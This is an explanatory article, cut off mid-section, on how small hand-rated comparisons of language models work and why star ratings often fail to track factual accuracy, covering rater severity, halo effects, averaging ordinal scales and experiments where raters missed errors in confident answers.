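# Comparing Language Models with a Few Hand-Rated Questions: What Star Ratings Show About Factual Accuracy

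## What is a small hand-rated comparison of language models?

A small hand-rated comparison is an informal test of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One person or a small panel asks two or more models the same questions, rates each answer (usually from one to five stars) and ranks the models by their average rating. "Small" means about five questions to a few dozen. A developer may also compare versions of the same model, such as the original and a fine-tuned copy, which has had extra training on specialized material, or a compressed copy that runs on cheaper hardware. The developer may also test one model under two system prompts, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The word *variant* covers all of these.

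### The procedure and its choices

The tester first chooses the question set, the list of questions that every variant will get, deciding on the topics, difficulty and number of questions. Most people draw on what they know. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers about how they try out models, and the most common methods were using tasks from their own work and reading the answers side by side. The British consumer organisation Which? instead took 15 personal finance questions from search trends. Difficulty also matters, because questions that every variant answers easily do little to distinguish them.

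The tester then collects the answers, normally one per question from each variant. This involves deciding whether the model may search the web, whether the tester may ask a follow-up, and whether each question gets a new chat so that earlier ones cannot influence the answer. *Evaluating the accuracy and communication quality of large language models*, a medical comparison, used a new chat for each of its twelve questions and no follow-ups. The tester also chooses how many answers to collect per question. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer on another *run* (generation). For this reason, a team of journalists and academics ran every summary prompt five times in the tests for CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025).

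Then someone rates the answers. It matters who does this, whether they know which variant wrote each answer, whether they look anything up, and what the stars are meant to measure. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a designer who was building a creative writing assistant. She ran much the same prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each line would sound like a real person if spoken aloud, and entered a mark out of ten in a "gigantic spreadsheet" to see which prompt did best. *Evaluating large language models in patient education* (Davis, Guevel and colleagues, 2026) used a more formal method. Three hip surgeons rated answers without knowing where they came from, using a written five-point scale whose top mark required accuracy, clarity and thoroughness.

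Averaging star ratings assumes that every step between stars is the same size. Stars form an *ordinal scale*, which means that four is better than three and three is better than two, but the two steps may differ in size.

Finally, the tester ranks the models from highest to lowest average rating. The tester can decide beforehand how large a gap between averages must be to count as a win, since otherwise any gap counts, however small.

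### Who works this way, and why

Developers make these comparisons when they choose between versions of a product. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 12 of whom started with "vibe checks", informal trials judged largely by feel. One of the 12 described moving on to a spreadsheet of answers from different models, prompts and settings for users to rate. Itzhak and colleagues found that 82% of the volunteers they surveyed had tested models with their own prompts, though people who answer a social media call for such a survey are probably more interested in testing models than most.

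Journalists run vibe checks to pick tools for their own work, and they also publish the results. In Tom's Guide's *I just gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same job interview*, a writer gives three chatbots the same tasks and names a winner for each round. Consumer organisations use more questions and a marking scheme, as in the 40-question test behind Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. Many clinicians also use the method. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies with human raters, mostly on panels of five or fewer.

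One attraction of a small hand-rated comparison is its low price. Zhang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Instruct* (2024), paid $0.76, plus platform charges, for two people's ratings of one answer. Ten questions put to two variants give twenty answers, so at that rate the comparison costs about $15 before platform charges. A tester who rates the answers alone pays nothing for ratings and needs perhaps twenty minutes, at a minute per answer. That is enough time to read a short answer and form an impression of it, but hardly enough to look up what it claims.

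Testers can also use their own questions. The usual alternative is a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks on which many models have published scores. Benchmarks are convenient but may have little to do with the tester's task, and one of the practitioners in the interviews called them "bordering on useless" for that purpose. One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* makes the same complaint, citing a popular benchmark that asks for the approximate cranial capacity of *Homo erectus*. It is hard to see how a correct answer would help a company choose a model for business advice. The essay considers a private collection of test prompts good enough for an individual getting a feel for a model, but not for an organisation that will rely on the model for thousands of tasks.

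The remaining reason is that open-ended answers have no single correct wording. A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but older automatic methods mark free text by comparing its words with those of a reference answer, which easily leads to errors. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone asking for a weekend activity when the reference answer is about sports. A reply that recommends dinner with friends would get a very low score for word overlap, although nothing is wrong with it. A human reader can see at once that the reply is acceptable, and researchers increasingly use another language model to make the same judgement. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found AI judges in 46% of the 2025 papers on text generation that it analysed, and human evaluation in 43%.

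Factual questions are only partly open-ended. There are many good ways to phrase the answer to "When did the war end?", but the date is either right or wrong. Because the wording can vary, it makes sense to have a person read the answers, but not to settle for that person's general impression of them.

### Accuracy, relevance and fluency

That general impression mixes several qualities, and three of them need to be distinguished for factual questions. *Factual accuracy* is whether the statements in an answer are true, as checked against sources. *Relevance* is whether the answer addresses the question. *Fluency* is how well the answer reads.

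Take the question "Which planet has the shortest day?" The correct answer is Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours. Suppose three variants reply as follows.

- "Mercury has the shortest day, because it lies closest to the Sun and moves faster than any other planet."
- "Mercury has the shortest year of any planet: it circles the Sun in about 88 Earth days."
- "Shortest day it is of Jupiter planet, who turn around in 10 hour about."

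The reply about Mercury's day is relevant and well written but false. The reason it gives consists of true statements, which makes the error harder to spot. The reply about Mercury's year is true and well written but answers a different question. Only the clumsy sentence about Jupiter answers the question correctly. A rater who does not know the answer could easily give that sentence the fewest stars.

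Researchers make similar distinctions, although their labels vary. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) lists fluency, coherence, relevance and factuality as the four common scoring criteria in language research, but it uses "relevance" to mean the importance of the content, which is not quite the sense used here. Fluency has a more settled meaning. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) defines it as whether sentences are grammatically correct and well written, so a false sentence can earn full marks. Some rating forms separate these faults. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, health professionals who disliked an answer could tick "off-topic" or "factual errors" as reasons. A single star rating doesn't record the reason. Two stars might mean an error, a digression or bad prose, and the average rating doesn't show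 which.

True but clumsily written answers have become rare. Yang and colleagues found that studies of dialogue systems now use fluency much less often as a criterion for human raters, and they attribute the decline to how well modern models write. If nearly every answer reads well, good prose no longer helps a rater tell a true answer from a false one.

People who run these comparisons mean to judge accuracy. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 92% said they look at correctness and 59% said they look at clarity. But these answers don't show how many errors they catch. Florent Daudens of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, doubts that people catch many errors in informal trials. He told CJR that someone comparing chatbots this way is "really only evaluating a stylistic preference".

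### An invented comparison

In a made-up example, a tester has two variants, A and B, and writes ten factual questions. Each variant answers each question once. One rater gives every answer one to five stars without looking anything up. Someone then checks all twenty answers against sources and marks those with factual errors as wrong.

| Question | A: stars | A: facts | B: stars | B: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
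| 1 | 5 | wrong | 4 | right |
| 2 | 4 | right | 4 | right |
| 3 | 5 | wrong | 4 | right |
| 4 | 4 | right | 5 | wrong |
| 5 | 5 | right | 4 | right |
| 6 | 3 | wrong | 3 | wrong |
| 7 | 5 | wrong | 4 | right |
| 8 | 4 | right | 4 | right |
| 9 | 4 | right | 3 | right |
| 10 | 5 | right | 4 | right |
| **Result** | **mean 4.4** | **6 of 10 right** | **mean 3.9** | **8 of 10 right** |

A's star rating is half a star higher than B's, but A gave four wrong answers and B gave two. A tester who looked only at the stars would unknowingly pick the variant that made twice as many errors. The ratings of individual answers are more misleading than the totals. Six of the twenty answers received five stars, and four of those six are wrong.

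The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence of how real raters behave. They show only that a comparison can come out this way even when the arithmetic is correct. A real comparison raises two questions. Does the variant with more stars also make fewer factual errors? And would it still rank higher with more data, or did it come out ahead because of the particular ten questions and answers used?

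Whether the ratings measure accuracy and whether there are enough of them are separate questions, but it is easy to answer one and believe that both are settled. With a thousand questions rated in the same way, the tester would know quite precisely which variant this rater prefers, but still not know which is more accurate. Carefully fact-checking ten answers per variant does measure accuracy, but on a very small sample.

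### Sample, average, spread and chance variation

The ten questions are a *sample*, a few cases that stand in for a much larger number, here all the questions that people might ask the variant. The single answer to each question is also a sample, because another run might have produced a different one.

The *average*, or mean, is the total number of stars divided by the number of questions. Variant A received 44 stars on ten questions, so its average is 4.4. With so few questions, a one-star change on a single answer moves the average by 0.1. A and B differ by five stars in total.

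An average doesn't show the *spread* of the ratings, or how much they differ from one another. Ten answers with four stars each have the same average as five answers with three stars and five with five, but the variant that produced the second set is much less predictable. The usual measure of spread is the *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. It is 0.70 stars for A and 0.57 for B, so the gap of 0.5 between their averages is smaller than either standard deviation. Some published comparisons print both figures. For example, *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* gives them for every model and quality.

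*Chance variation* is the difference between one sample and the next when nothing about the variants has changed. If a fair coin is tossed ten times, it has only about a one-in-four chance of landing heads exactly five times. If it is tossed a thousand times, the share of heads is nearly always between 45% and 55%. Similarly, two variants of equal quality would seldom get identical averages on ten questions, so one would usually seem better. A half-star gap therefore suggests a real difference only if it is larger than the gaps that chance commonly produces. The same applies to B's lead of eight right answers to six in the fact-check, which comes from the same ten questions.

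## What goes into a star rating besides the answer?

Two people who read the same answer often rate it differently. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, three people scored the same 300 cases. Any two of them gave the same score about half the time (46% to 53%) and were within one point about four times in five. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two people rated 300 machine-written passages from one to five, and their ratings differed by 0.82 points on average, which is more than the half-star difference between the invented variants A and B.

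Some of this disagreement is noise, which shrinks when many people's ratings are averaged. When eight people scored image captions for *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), they used the scale quite differently, but their averages agreed well with the reference scores. Other influences raise or lower all the ratings of one variant together, and averaging does not remove them.

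### From an impression to a number

A rater has to turn an impression of the answer into one of five numbers. The labels on the scale narrow the choice and determine what the number measures. On the scale for the 300 passages, five meant text that is "exceptionally clear, coherent, and well-structured", which a false passage can easily be. OpenAI used a stricter scale when it had people rate summaries of news articles. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reprints the instructions, under which a summary with any statement that was not in the article, however small, could get at most five points out of seven for accuracy, no matter how well it was written.

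If the labels are vague, the other answers become the yardstick. A decent answer might get four stars after three poor ones and three stars after three excellent ones. A first impression need not last, though. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had suggested for tables of emissions data, and the accuracy of the first three sets of suggestions made no difference to how they treated the next seven. (This doesn't rule out a contrast with the answer immediately before.)

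Raters may also use different parts of the scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, imagine a 100-point scale on which one person rates only from 0 to 10 and another only from 90 to 100. They suggest defining both ends of the scale by showing raters a fully correct answer and a fully incorrect one. That can work for translation but not for stories, because good stories have too little in common. Short factual questions are more like translation, so a tester could supply both examples.

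### One rating or several

When raters give a single overall rating, each decides privately how much weight to give accuracy, relevance and fluency, and may weigh them differently from one question to the next. If they rate each quality separately, the tester can make the weighting explicit and report accuracy on its own.

But a rater's overall impression tends to colour their judgement of each separate quality, which is called the *halo effect*. In the OpenAI data, 15 trained raters scored summaries for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the four scores rose and fell together, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. Part of this pattern probably reflects real differences between summaries, since a summary that is good in one respect is often good in others, but the figure doesn't show how much is due to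 the halo effect.

Rating the qualities at different times helps. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that scores for different qualities become less correlated when raters judge each one in a separate task, though this costs more. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar effect with language models: halo halved when they scored each quality of an essay in a separate request. A person with twenty answers could rate them all for accuracy and then start again for fluency. The accuracy rating is still an impression if the rater looks nothing up.

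### Stars or a choice between two answers

Instead of asking for stars, the tester can show the rater both models' answers to a question and ask which is better. A strict rater and a lenient one can then easily agree, because neither has to decide what four stars means. *WebDevJudge* (2025) tried both methods with language models as judges of web development, and the judges did consistently better when comparing two results than when grading one, though human raters may not gain as much.

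However, a choice between two answers doesn't record how much better the winner is. Suppose one variant would get four stars on each of four questions, and another would get five, five, five and two. The second wins three questions out of four, even if its two-star answer is a disaster. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that people may prefer a system's output more than half the time and still not want the system, because it sometimes fails catastrophically.

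Another method is to have the rater read a sample from both systems and then estimate how likely he or she is to prefer one system to the other. In a test on stories by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes, this method recovered all five expected preferences, such as a preference for larger models over smaller ones, while averaged five-point ratings recovered two. This comparison relies on the assumption that larger models write better stories, which is fair for the GPT-3 family.

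None of these methods gives the rater knowledge they lack. If the rater in the invented comparison had picked the answer with more stars, A would have won six questions and B one, with three ties. On three of the six questions A would have won, A's answer was wrong and B's was right.

### Why averaging needs equal steps

A variant rated 4, 4, 4, 4 averages 4.0, and one rated 5, 5, 5, 2 averages 4.25, so the uneven variant ranks higher. But if this rater sees only half as much difference between four and five stars as between other neighbouring ratings, five stars are worth 4.5. The uneven variant then averages (3 × 4.5 + 2) ÷ 4 = 3.875 and ranks lower, although the stars are the same. The order reverses whenever the step from four to five stars is worth less than two-thirds of the other steps.

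The step from four stars to five could be larger than the other steps, and the ratings alone don't show its size. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) describes people who move easily from three to four but keep five for something exceptional.

Counting each variant's answers with at least two stars, at least three, and so on shows whether the size of the steps between stars matters in a comparison. If one variant is ahead or level in every count, it stays ahead whatever the size of the steps. A and B pass this check, but the even and uneven variants fail it, because the even one has more answers with at least four stars (four against three) and the uneven one has more with five (three against none).

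| Answers with at least | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 stars | 10 | 10 |
| 3 stars | 10 | 10 |
| 4 stars | 9 | 8 |
| 5 stars | 5 | 1 |

A therefore still leads in stars despite this objection, but the lead could be smaller. If the top step counts as half a step, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3.

Even if the steps between stars are equal, averaging can mislead because raters have to round. Suppose a rater privately places two answers from one variant at 3.1 each and rounds both up to four stars. The other variant's answers are at 3.0 and 3.9 and get three and four stars. The first variant wins by 4.0 to 3.5, although the rater privately prefers the other by 3.45 to 3.1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such a reversal can happen only if the private averages are less than one star apart. Two versions of the same model are usually that close.

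### The dispute over averaging

Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether to average ratings. The psychologist Rensis Likert, after whom agree-or-disagree scales are named, told researchers to add up or average a person's answers to several related questions. Defenders say that these totals behave enough like measurements, and that standard statistical methods still work well enough on them. Critics reply that averaging doesn't make unequal steps between ratings equal. Syiem and Velloso cite work by the psychologists Liddell and Kruschke, who showed that assuming equal steps can produce false differences, hide real ones and even reverse the order of two averages.

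There is more agreement about single questions. According to Syiem and Velloso, most researchers accept that methods which assume equal steps are unsuitable for one question with ordered answers, and a star rating of one answer looks much like such a question. Many researchers use these methods anyway. In a random sample of 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found that 319 of the 527 tests they could classify assumed equal steps. In 154 cases the researchers had used a "non-parametric" test, a kind reputed to assume less. One of these is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which many people would choose for comparing two variants on the same questions. It begins by subtracting one rating from the other, so a lead of five to four counts the same as a lead of three to two.

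Other papers are less strict about averaging ratings. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) repeats the usual objections and adds that an average hides disagreement, since one person who disagrees and another who strongly agrees average to "agree". It nevertheless suggests that both the average and the breakdown may be useful. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) reviews the same debate in research on life satisfaction, where methods that assume equal steps between ratings and methods that don't (ordinal methods) have often given similar results. Yet changing the spacing of the scale can overturn many conclusions. Ordinal methods have a similar problem when researchers use them to compare averages, so switching to them doesn't settle the debate.

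In a small comparison, reporting an average seems reasonable when the counts in a table like the one above all support the same conclusion. If they don't, the counts are more informative than the average.

### How ordinal regression works

Syiem and Velloso recommend *ordinal regression*, a family of methods that use the order of the ratings without assuming anything about their spacing. The version they explain, the cumulative link model, places the rater's opinion on a hidden continuous scale. Opinions of one variant's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Four cutpoints divide the scale into five stretches, one for each number of stars, and the stretches can have any width.

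The share of ratings at each star level gives a rough estimate of the cutpoints. If 10% of the ratings are one star, the lowest cutpoint is at −1.28, because 10% of a standard bell curve lies below that value. If another 15% are two stars, the next cutpoint is at −0.67, with 25% of the curve below it.

The other variant has the same cutpoints, but its bell curve may lie further up or down the scale. The size of that shift is the result of the comparison:

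P(*k* stars or fewer) = F(cutpoint above *k* − shift)

Here P is a probability, and F is the share of the standard bell curve below a given value.

In the invented ratings, two of B's ten are three stars or fewer and nine are four or fewer, which puts the two upper cutpoints at −0.84 and 1.28. (Nobody gave one or two stars, so the ratings give no information about the lower cutpoints.) Five of A's ratings are four stars or fewer, which requires a shift of 1.28. But only one is three stars or fewer, which requires a shift of 0.44. A statistics program estimates the cutpoints and the shift together and finds a compromise.

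The standard model assumes that a variant shifts by the same amount at every cutpoint, so the two shifts should be equal. With ten ratings each, chance can easily produce a mismatch this large. A variant that is usually excellent but occasionally terrible is a more serious problem, because its curve is wider, not just shifted. Extended versions of the model allow for differences in width, but they need more data than ten questions provide.

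Syiem and Velloso re-analysed an experiment to show that the method can change a conclusion. About a hundred people had learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality, and the original analysis had found no difference between four ways of learning on any of nine workload questions. Ordinal regression gave p-values of 0.019 for physical demand and 0.037 for stress when they compared people who had watched an avatar of themselves with people who had practised. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real one.) This example isn't strong evidence for the method, and the logical case is better. Nine questions with three comparisons each make 27 comparisons, so chance alone should produce one or two p-values below 0.05.

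The other re-analysis is more relevant to star ratings. Thirty people exercised in front of a screen whose height was fixed, adjusted by hand or adjusted automatically, and rated the physical demand each time. Adjusting by hand rather than automatically shifted the ratings by 0.76 on the hidden scale, while the standard deviation between people was 1.37, so the ratings depended more on the person than on how the screen was adjusted.

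### Strict and lenient raters

*Severity* is a rater's tendency to give low marks whatever the quality of the answer. The usual tool for measuring it is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. In August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine language models that answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. The comparison group was the 11,143 people who had rated comments for the original dataset. These were not star ratings of chatbot answers, but *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a model of the same form for five-point ratings of summaries. For stars, it reads:

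log (probability of *k* stars ÷ probability of *k* − 1 stars) = θ − δ − α − τ

- θ is the quality of the answer.
- δ is how hard it is to get high marks on the quality in question, such as accuracy or fluency.
- α is the rater's severity.
- τ is how hard it is to get from *k* − 1 stars to *k*.

An average rater might be equally likely to give a particular answer four or five stars. For a rater whose severity is one unit higher, the odds of giving five rather than four fall from even to about 1 to 2.7. When that rater gives the answer either four or five stars, it gets five only 27% of the time.

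The model can separate severity from quality because several raters score the same answers. A rater who gives lower marks than everyone else on most of them is probably severe, while an answer that everyone marks down is probably poor.

In the hate speech study, a severe rater is one who is reluctant to choose the more hateful response. All nine language models were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the models became significantly more severe, by factors of 1.3 to 1.8 in the odds of choosing the next more hateful response. They also tested whether each model was more severe or more lenient about comments aimed at each of 14 groups of people, and 82 of the 126 results were significant. A single severity figure per rater is therefore a simplification, since a rater may be strict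 about history and lenient about cooking.

Agreement between raters doesn't rule out such problems. Two people can rank every answer identically while one always gives a star less. Sunkavalli had 12 language models mark Brazilian practice exam essays out of 1,000. Their scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points. On a set of English essays, two trained human raters differed in severity by only about 1% of the range, which suggests that training helps.

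Differences in how severely raters score can also change a ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a Rasch model to ratings of the OpenAI summaries, with separate thresholds for each rater. *VetScore* (2026) does the same for people judging how harmful veterinary claims could be. Three of the 15 summary raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, including one who also kept to the middle of the scale. After the adjustment, two language models trained on human feedback ranked above both the human-written summaries and the model that had led on raw averages. The new ranking is tentative because a joint Rasch model of all the summarisers didn't work. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted one for each summariser instead, and scores from separate fits may not share a zero point. They call their results a proof of concept.

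Dividing the ratings badly between raters can easily create a false difference. Suppose two variants are equally good. Ruth is lenient and would give either an average of 4.4 stars, while Omar is strict and would give either 3.4.

| Who rates what | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth rates A, Omar rates B | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Ruth and Omar both rate A and B | 3.9 | 3.9 |

In the upper row, A wins by a full star, and more questions would only make this false result look more certain. A Rasch model can't correct it either, because Omar's low ratings could equally come from a strict rater or a poor variant. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish stress that raters must overlap, and mention three to five raters per answer. With fewer raters, the tester can at least have the same people rate A's and B's answers to each question, so that a strict rater lowers both ratings without changing the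 difference between them.

One person rated every answer in the invented comparison, so the rater's severity doesn't explain A's lead. But comparing A's 4.4 with the 4.1 that someone else gave a third model would be a mistake.

### What the rater expects of the model

A rater who has heard that a model is the best available may read its answers more kindly. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (July 2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues tested whether such expectations persist once people use the model. Each of their 162 participants worked with one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family, after seeing a page that introduced the model. A third of the participants read an accurate page, another third read about a more capable model than the one they got (the "oversold" group), and the rest read about a less capable one (the "undersold" group).

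Everyone then did three tasks with the model: recreating a target image, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. GPT-5 scored the results. Participants filled in questionnaires about the model before and after the tasks.

The page affected ratings before anyone used the model. The oversold group rated the model's usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.96 in the undersold group, and its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79. After the tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen, but the gap had not fully closed.

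Each step up in the model's actual level raised the score for the quality of the work by 0.44 standard deviations, while the description had no significant effect. These scores hardly predicted how people's opinions changed. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship, the figures were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence. Whether the model had met expectations was a much better predictor (0.47 and 0.50), as was the confidence people had gained in working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

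The paper's title is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports. The coefficients measure the change in opinion during a session, not the final opinion. People who have just said that a model exceeded their expectations will naturally think better of it than before, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. The quality scores were also noisy, which weakens any link with opinions. GPT-5's scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. And nobody rated individual answers or had to judge facts. The experiment shows that a description can shift people's opinion of a model and that doing three tasks with the model may not fully undo the shift. How much this would change a star rating on a factual question is unknown.

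Raters' general attitudes to AI matter too. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who disliked AI corrected its suggestions more often, sometimes wrongly, but they were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors pass. If every answer in a comparison comes from an AI, this attitude affects the ratings of all variants, though it may still favour the one whose errors are harder to spot.

### Hidden names and shuffled answers

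Hiding the model names is the obvious way to keep raters' expectations from affecting their ratings, and Morabito and colleagues recommend it for any evaluation that relies on users' judgement. They add that it works only if people can't recognise the model from its output. A regular user may know a chatbot by its headings or its habit of ending with a question. The tester can delete a model's name from an answer, but editing out its style would change the answer being tested. A developer who has spent a month on a fine-tuned copy can also recognise its output, and should let someone else do the rating.

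Shuffling the answers addresses the effect of position. If A's answer always comes first, the rater always judges B's against it and soon learns which variant is which. Choosing the order at random for each of ten questions would put the same variant first on eight or more of them about one time in nine, so it is better to put each variant first on five questions, with the five chosen at random. The contrast between neighbouring answers still affects the ratings, but it no longer favours one variant throughout.

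Neither precaution changes how a rater uses the scale. The steps between stars are still uneven, a good overall impression still affects the accuracy rating, and two raters who each see only one variant still produce a false gap between the variants. The precautions also don't correct a rater's factual mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that Mercury has the shortest day will mark down the clumsy sentence about Jupiter wherever it appears and whatever name is attached to it.

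## Do raters mark down well-written answers that are wrong?

In the invented comparison, the rater gave wrong answers slightly more stars on average than right ones. Variant A's four wrong answers average 4.5 stars and its six right answers average 4.3. Variant B's two wrong answers average 4.0 and its eight right answers average 3.9. Real raters may do better, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

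Raters may not mark down an answer that contains an error because they miss the error, or because they notice it but forgive it when the rest of the answer is good. A rater who likes an answer may also be slower to suspect its facts, which is an example of the halo effect. A star rating alone doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have had to collect error reports alongside the ratings or plant errors themselves.

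### What a factual error costs

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, compared star ratings with error reports for 900 texts. Four language models of the time wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. Each text summarised a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, rated the texts from one to five by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group reported whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error:

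- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- opinions or offers of help that are beyond a chatbot's scope
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- the wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- false statements
- misrepresentation of the request, such as the article to be summarised
- self-contradiction

The people who looked for errors and the people who only rated the texts had to be separate groups, because looking for errors changes the overall rating. Those who looked for errors also rated the texts, and almost every kind of error was more closely related to their ratings than to the ratings of people who had never seen the list of error types.

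Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowers the overall rating when the other kinds stay the same. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error made no measurable difference, but these were the rarest.

Raters may have missed the false statements rather than ignored them, since false statements are harder to spot than refusals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers scored 0.94 on whether a text contained a refusal and only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Unreliable error reports make the estimated effect of an error on the star rating too small, even if raters do mark down the errors they notice. Either way, factual errors hardly change the stars, so the explanation matters little to someone choosing between two variants.

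The high cost of refusals is a problem too. A variant that declines to answer when it is unsure could easily lose more stars than one that guesses and gets it wrong. (These were refusals of reasonable requests, and raters might be kinder to a plain "I don't know" about an obscure fact.)

### When an off-topic answer seems false

The same experiment included a more direct test of the halo effect. In some of the pairs that raters saw, Hosking and colleagues replaced one answer with the same model's answer to a different request. A rater might read a question about making sloe gin followed by good instructions for cleaning a carpet. The swapped answer deserves a low mark for relevance, but the swap doesn't affect whether its statements are true. Under the raters' instructions, information that is correct but irrelevant should pass on factuality and fail on relevance.

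The raters were paying attention. They gave the swapped answer the lower overall rating more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked it down for relevance, and reported no more repetition, refusals or formatting errors than usual. But they also reported more false statements and self-contradictions.

The extra reports of false statements could have a cause other than a halo effect. If the request is for a description of a lamp and the text describes a kettle, a rater may read the text as false claims about the lamp. Reports of self-contradiction are better evidence of a halo effect, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request.

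Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and then find more faults in an answer they already dislike. A rater could likewise call the true sentence about Mercury's year false because it is off-topic. The researchers think precise instructions, several examples and training would only partly help.

The swapped answers show that a bad impression can make raters see errors that don't exist. A tester who picks the variant with the most stars has the opposite worry, that raters will miss real errors when an answer makes a good impression.

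### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested this by using system prompts, hidden from the raters, to make the models write cautiously or assertively. They also checked 300 answers themselves, about 60 in each of five styles, to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
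|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The more errors crowdworkers reported in a style, the fewer the researchers found. Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. In the assertive answers, the researchers found errors about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did.

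With about 60 answers per style, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers, so it is weak evidence that assertive answers really contained more errors. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also knew what they were testing, so they were not neutral judges. But none of this easily explains the large gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

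The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was a little over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes reading two answers and checking both for several kinds of error. Few people could verify much in that time, and a tester who spends a minute on each answer has even less.

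Crowdworkers missed most errors in both technical and simple answers, and technical language didn't make them noticeably worse at spotting errors. The researchers found errors in 18.6% of answers written in technical language and 25.0% of those written as if for a child, while crowdworkers reported errors in 4.4% and 5.1%.

Answers that seemed more assertive also got better overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show whether raters reward confidence or whether good answers come across as confident.

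A simple calculation shows how tone could decide a comparison. Suppose that A is assertive and B is cautious, that a rater would otherwise give them equal ratings, and that each error the rater notices costs two stars. Dividing the crowdworkers' figures by the researchers' gives a rough estimate of the share of errors that raters notice: 9% for assertive answers and 57% for cautious ones. The average loss per answer is then:

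stars lost = share of answers that are wrong × share of errors noticed × stars lost per noticed error

- A: 0.4 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.07 stars
- B: 0.2 × 0.57 × 2 = 0.23 stars

B makes half as many errors as A but loses about three times as many stars. If the rater noticed every error and deducted two stars for each, A would lose 0.8 stars and B 0.4, so B would be rated higher. The two-star penalty is an assumption, and the shares are approximate because the crowdworkers and the researchers may have found errors in different answers. A different penalty would change how many stars each variant loses, but not which one loses more.

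### Long wrong answers and short right ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) planted errors in answers to 40 general questions that need no special expertise. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each question, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. Each set of six had a correct answer, one with a minor factual error, one with several minor factual errors, one with several major factual errors, one with spelling mistakes and one with grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then read all the answers and edited those that didn't fit their description.

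The correct answer to "What are the most effective ways to deal with stress?" recommends exercise, sleep and a healthy diet. The answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and a combination of flute-playing and yoga called Floga.

A total of 377 crowdworkers compared the answers two at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. They judged every pair of answers to every question in both orders, 5,280 comparisons in all, and had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200 comparisons. They had at least a master's degree and had attended two tutorials on how to judge the answers, but they were not specialists in stress or any other topic.

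Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1,000 points. After each comparison the winner gains points and the loser gives up the same number, and the transfer is larger when the result is a surprise. What matters is the difference between two ratings, from which one can calculate the expected result:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

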